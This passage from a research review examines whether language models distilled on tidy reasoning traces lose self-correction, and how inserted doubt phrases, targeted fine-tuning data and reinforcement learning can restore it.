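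Luo and colleagues' results suggested that deleting wrong approaches does harm. Kang and colleagues' design is cleaner because they replaced one complete, natural trace with another, which left no gaps to patch. Some of the loss in the deletion experiment may therefore come from the editing itself or from having fewer approaches.

Even so, a trace with no wrong answers isn't necessarily tidy, because it can contain attempts that the model gave up before reaching an answer. Qwen3-8B presumably made many such attempts in both sets. The experiment suggests that student models gain little from traces in which a finished answer is overturned, at least in competition mathematics, the only subject it tested. It didn't test whether they need examples of abandoning an unfinished approach.

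Even students trained only on traces with a real correction almost never fixed a wrong answer at the next attempt. This complicates the usual comparison between tidy and original traces, because training on tidier traces could have lowered this correction rate only slightly.

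## Whether self-correction can be put back

A student that doesn't correct its mistakes may still have the ability to do so, in which case a small intervention should be enough to make it start. If training erased the ability, or the student never had it, the student needs new training. Researchers have tried interventions ranging from a single inserted sentence to a full course of reinforcement learning.

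### Inserting a doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* describes the lightest intervention. The researchers collected the wrong responses of two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, to problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. They cut each response off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, added either nothing or one of four phrases, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", and had the model continue from there.

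The condition with no phrase is needed because the cut alone can lead to a right answer. If it falls before the mistake, the model may avoid the mistake when it generates the rest again. With a phrase, around 15% of the wrong responses ended in a right answer. Without one, the rate was lower and fell almost to zero for cuts at 90%, probably because the mistake usually comes earlier than that. The phrases had their largest advantage at these late cuts, so resampling can't explain the whole effect. The wording made little difference, and a statement of doubt worked without any instruction to check.

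The researchers treat this as support for their assumption that doubt is informative. The support would be stronger if they had also inserted a neutral phrase, such as "Let me continue", to see whether any interruption helps. They also tested only wrong responses, but in ordinary use a cue would also interrupt right ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, correcting 15% of the wrong answers raises accuracy by three percentage points. That gain disappears if the cue also makes the model abandon about 4% of its right answers.

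### Correcting other people's errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for unused ability by showing models the same error in two places. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and someone has already written "The answer is 3." If that sentence is in the user's message, the model corrects it. If it is at the start of the model's own reply, the model stops there and leaves the error standing. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

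blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 100% means the model corrects only the user's errors. The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors from a language model. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models often left errors in their own text that they were capable of fixing.

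Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases when the error was in its own reply, and in 86.8% after "Wait" was added. With thinking switched on, it reached the right answer in 84.3%.

These figures are high partly because every test item contains an error, so "Wait" is always justified. The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on what they could have caught, since a model may also overlook an error it knows how to fix. Even so, these rates are not far from the 15% of failed responses that became correct after an expression of doubt. Both results suggest that models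 have some unused ability to correct themselves, but that it covers only a modest share of the mistakes they actually make.

Neither experiment used a student trained on reconstructed traces. The chemistry student comes closest, and asking it to reconsider did not make it more accurate. But that instruction was in the prompt, which is a different kind of cue from one placed partway through a trace.

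Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that is tidy in much the same way as reconstructed traces. In five widely used instruction datasets, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui argues that people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and that synthetic data reflects this preference.

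### Small doses of data

If distilled models lose self-correction because their training data lacks examples of it, a few thousand examples might be enough to restore it. Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from one of the two reasoning datasets, then compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek had trained on about 600,000 reasoning traces.

| Test problems | Blind spot before | After 5,306 traces | After about 600,000 traces |
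|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9 | 8.8 / 61.9 | 49.0 / 46.2 |
| School word problems | 97.1 | 34.7 / 36.3 | 13.4 / 59.9 |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9 | 21.2 / 23.2 | 0.5 / 48.9 |

*Blind spot (%), followed in the last two columns by the share of errors in the model's own reply from which it reached the right answer (%).*

The small dose cut the average blind spot by 76%. A limit of 1,024 tokens excluded most of the mathematical traces, so over 98% of the traces in the dose were not about mathematics. The student therefore can't have learned much mathematics from them and probably picked up a general habit of checking.

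The blind spot is a ratio, so a model can bring it close to zero while correcting few errors of either kind. On the two harder sets, the model trained on more traces reached the right answer far more often. A few thousand traces seem to be enough to make a model try to correct itself, but not enough for it to do so well.

Fine-tuning on even fewer traces can help or harm, depending on the student model. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* also reports fine-tuning on LIMO-v2, a public set of 800 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per response. Scores on AIME 2024 rose by up to 2.6 times for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. These models solved only four or five of the 30 problems before training, so a doubling would mean four or five more. Other models of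 similar size and initial accuracy became much worse after training on the same traces.

The paper attributes the difference to the probability each model gave, before training on the traces, to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" where they occur in those traces. In the models that improved, these words were less likely than the average token but still plausible. In the models that got worse, they were so unlikely that the models would almost never have written them. If this explanation is right, 800 examples can make self-correction more frequent only in models that already had some tendency to self-correct.

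A student model that assigns such a low probability to "Wait" might learn to write the word before it learns what should follow. But the evidence for the paper's account is a correlation across a few models, and the models that assign "Wait" a low probability may simply have seen less reasoning text of any kind.

The same paper had lowered five models' scores by training them on 800 doubt-free traces. It did not train one model on tidy traces and then on searching ones, which would have tested directly whether searching traces can undo the effect of tidy ones.

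### Training text that contains the repair

Other researchers write failure and recovery into the training text. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) adds a data format and a training objective that teach a model when and where to backtrack. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Agent-R, which uses tree search to construct examples that return from a wrong path to a right one, and ASTRO, which teaches models to reason like a search algorithm, with explicit reflection and backtracking.

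In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) compared the same traces with and without their dead ends, a comparison the step-deletion experiments lacked. Each problem requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy every constraint on a list. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed values, checked the constraints, wrote a fixed marker whenever one failed, and revised the values. A solver program confirmed the final values in 496 of 500 traces. For the control, a script deleted each conflict and the steps it undid, leaving a direct path to the same solution. Dixit and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version.

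On 40 new problems, the student trained on full traces backtracked twice, and the control student never did. Two cases are too few to conclude anything. If training made no difference and two of the 80 responses backtracked, both would come from the student trained on full traces about a quarter of the time. The count also included only responses with the conflict marker, which was absent from the control student's training data, so it could have missed backtracking that the control student expressed in different wording.

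Dixit and colleagues don't report how many problems either student solved. In the example they print, the student sets a variable to false because constraint 1 requires it, finds that constraint 2 fails, and switches the variable to true. The student has copied the form of a repair, but the new value breaks constraint 1 as the trace describes it.

Writing mistakes into a trace has an obvious cost, because the standard loss trains the student to produce every token, including the mistakes. Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic-R1*, leave the failed part out of the sum:

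loss = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a failed attempt and 1 for the rest. The failed attempt stays in the context, so the student learns what to write after one but is not trained to produce one.

Du and colleagues built their traces from the outputs of two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in words, and a coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the coding agent failed and R1 succeeded, they linked the two attempts with a set sentence such as "Wait, the code is not correct, let's try text reasoning". They did this for 1,393 of the 2,678 examples. R1 was not given the agent's attempt, so its text can't diagnose what went wrong. It starts again with another method, which is closer to backtracking than to self-correction.

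| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2025 | AMC | Problems with very large answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40.7 | 84.8 | 56.3 |
| Trained on single attempts | 34.0 | 50.8 | 40.0 |
| Trained on joined attempts | 40.7 | 82.2 | 59.3 |

*Accuracy (%) with a limit of 32,768 tokens.*

Du and colleagues present the difference between the last two rows as the benefit of joining attempts. Compared with the first row, though, joining mostly prevented damage that training on single attempts would have done. Du and colleagues didn't train a student with the failed parts included in the loss, so we don't know how much excluding them helps. It may help accuracy only a little, since Yu and colleagues found that students learned nearly as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones.

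Du and colleagues trained the student a second time, using its own attempts at problems it sometimes failed. They added a teacher's solution after a wrong trace, or a teacher's confirmation after a right one. The student was thus trained to recover from its own mistakes, a remedy that follows from the theory of compounding error. The first round had lowered its MATH-500 score from 89.2% to 82.4%, and the second raised it to 93.3%.

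In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) build almost all the training data from the student's mistakes. They sample five solutions to each problem from the student and pick a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3.2 then writes up to five corrections. Its instructions depend on whether the student keeps giving the same wrong answer or gives different ones. In 90% of the training examples, the input is the question and the wrong solution, and the target is a short diagnosis, any steps that were right, and a corrected continuation. Here too, the student is not trained to produce the error.

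The researchers keep the correction whose opening sentences the student model assigns the highest probability. On average over five mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.9% after training on the teacher's direct solutions to the same problems, 76.6% with a randomly chosen correction, and 79.0% with the most probable one. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 78.1%, 79.0% and 80.0%. Training on random corrections therefore added less than a point for each model, and choosing the most probable correction added a further 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek. This agrees with the explanation of the LIMO results, in which a student learns a habit only if it already assigns the wording a reasonably high probability. The scores don't measure how often either student corrects itself after training.

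A method can also use a student's failed drafts without showing them to the student. REDIST, which Li and colleagues introduce in *Beyond the Answer*, starts with drafts that the student, Qwen3-8B, writes in response to questions about several documents. If the chosen draft is wrong, a larger model is given the draft, the documents and the right answer, and rewrites the draft as a short explanation that must not mention it. The student therefore trains on a tidy trace written by a model that already knew the answer. REDIST repaired 1,004 of 1,625 failed drafts.

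Training on the failed drafts instead of the repairs lowered accuracy on a related set of questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 68.6% to 62.6%. But that control pairs faulty reasoning with a right answer, so it shows only that training on repaired traces works better than training on faulty ones. Leaving the student's draft out of the rewriting prompt lowered accuracy more, to 48.3%, which is below the untrained model's 51.6%. Li and colleagues didn't measure backtracking, but their results suggest that a tidy trace can be useful if it stays close to the student's own reasoning, at least when the student has documents that support each step.

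### What reinforcement learning needs to start from

Reinforcement learning can let a student learn from its own attempts that checking helps. But like the chemistry student's self-training, it can only strengthen what the student already does in some successful attempts.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) show in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that the starting model strongly affects the results of reinforcement learning. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game that generalises the 24 puzzle to other numbers and targets. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

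According to labels assigned by a language model, Qwen's responses contained much more verification and backtracking from the start, along with subgoal setting and working backwards from the target. Llama's contained little of any of these habits, and even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. Training samples four attempts per problem, so a habit that appears in one attempt in a hundred would turn up on only about 4% of problems, compared with 59% for a habit that appears in one attempt in five. In both cases, the habit is rewarded only if the attempt succeeds.

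Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits caused the difference by fine-tuning the models on Countdown traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to display chosen habits. After fine-tuning on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. When the traces included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while setting subgoals and working backwards faded. Every set of habits included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show what the other habits would have done without it.

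Priming the model on traces with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as the traces showed the same habits. This goes further than the finding that students can learn from wrong traces, because here the benefit comes from later practice. A trace that checks and backtracks but still reaches a wrong answer can give the model habits to practise, and the reward then reinforces the attempts in which checking leads to a right answer.

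Length alone didn't help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the priming traces were empty or contained only placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones. Training on empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had shown before. Empty traces differ from tidy ones, but this result suggests that fine-tuning can remove behaviour that reinforcement learning would have built on.

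A second test used text that resembles tidy traces more closely. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the four habits, then had a model rewrite each group as 8.3 million tokens of questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen's gains from reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the set that showed the habits, but improved little after pretraining on the set with few of them. Both sets had the same format and amount of text, so those factors can't explain the gap, although pages that show these habits may differ in other ways.

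These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that the share of corrected answers in training traces made no difference to scores. Kang and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning and varied only corrections of finished answers, whereas Gandhi and colleagues went on to reinforcement learning. A habit that doesn't improve a student model's scores right after fine-tuning can still be necessary for later gains. Backtracking is also especially useful in Countdown, because most first moves fail and a wrong total is easy to recognise.

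*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that even on Countdown, models trained to backtrack did not always beat models that produced several direct solutions in parallel. The result depended on the task, the model's size and the training method. Training on explicit search traces can tie a model to the search order in those traces and make its output wordy. Reinforcement learning helped, because the models trained to backtrack then found efficient strategies that were not in their traces.

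A model can also stop writing out its checks while it continues to search. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Counting words that express doubt would make this look like a loss of self-correction, although the model was solving more puzzles than before.

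### Practising recovery from bad reasoning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every attempt starts from the question, so a model practises recovering only from errors it happens to make. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts some attempts partway through flawed reasoning about safety. The opening leans towards helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, and the model earns a high reward only if it changes course. As in *Agentic-R1*, the model is trained only on what it writes after the flawed part.

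Two distilled reasoning models trained this way handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones than they did after ordinary reinforcement learning. They also reconsidered their reasoning more often, including when nobody had planted a flaw in it, and kept their mathematical ability. Removing the flawed openings from training removed the extra reflection. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar result from fine-tuning. Teaching two small models to back out of unsafe text improved their safety more than training them on the safe answer alone.

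The flawed openings came from other models, so they may differ from a student model's own mistakes. Peng, Chen and colleagues also did not use flawed openings in their mathematics problems. No one has yet tested whether the same practice would help a student trained on tidy traces catch a dropped condition or a wrong sum.
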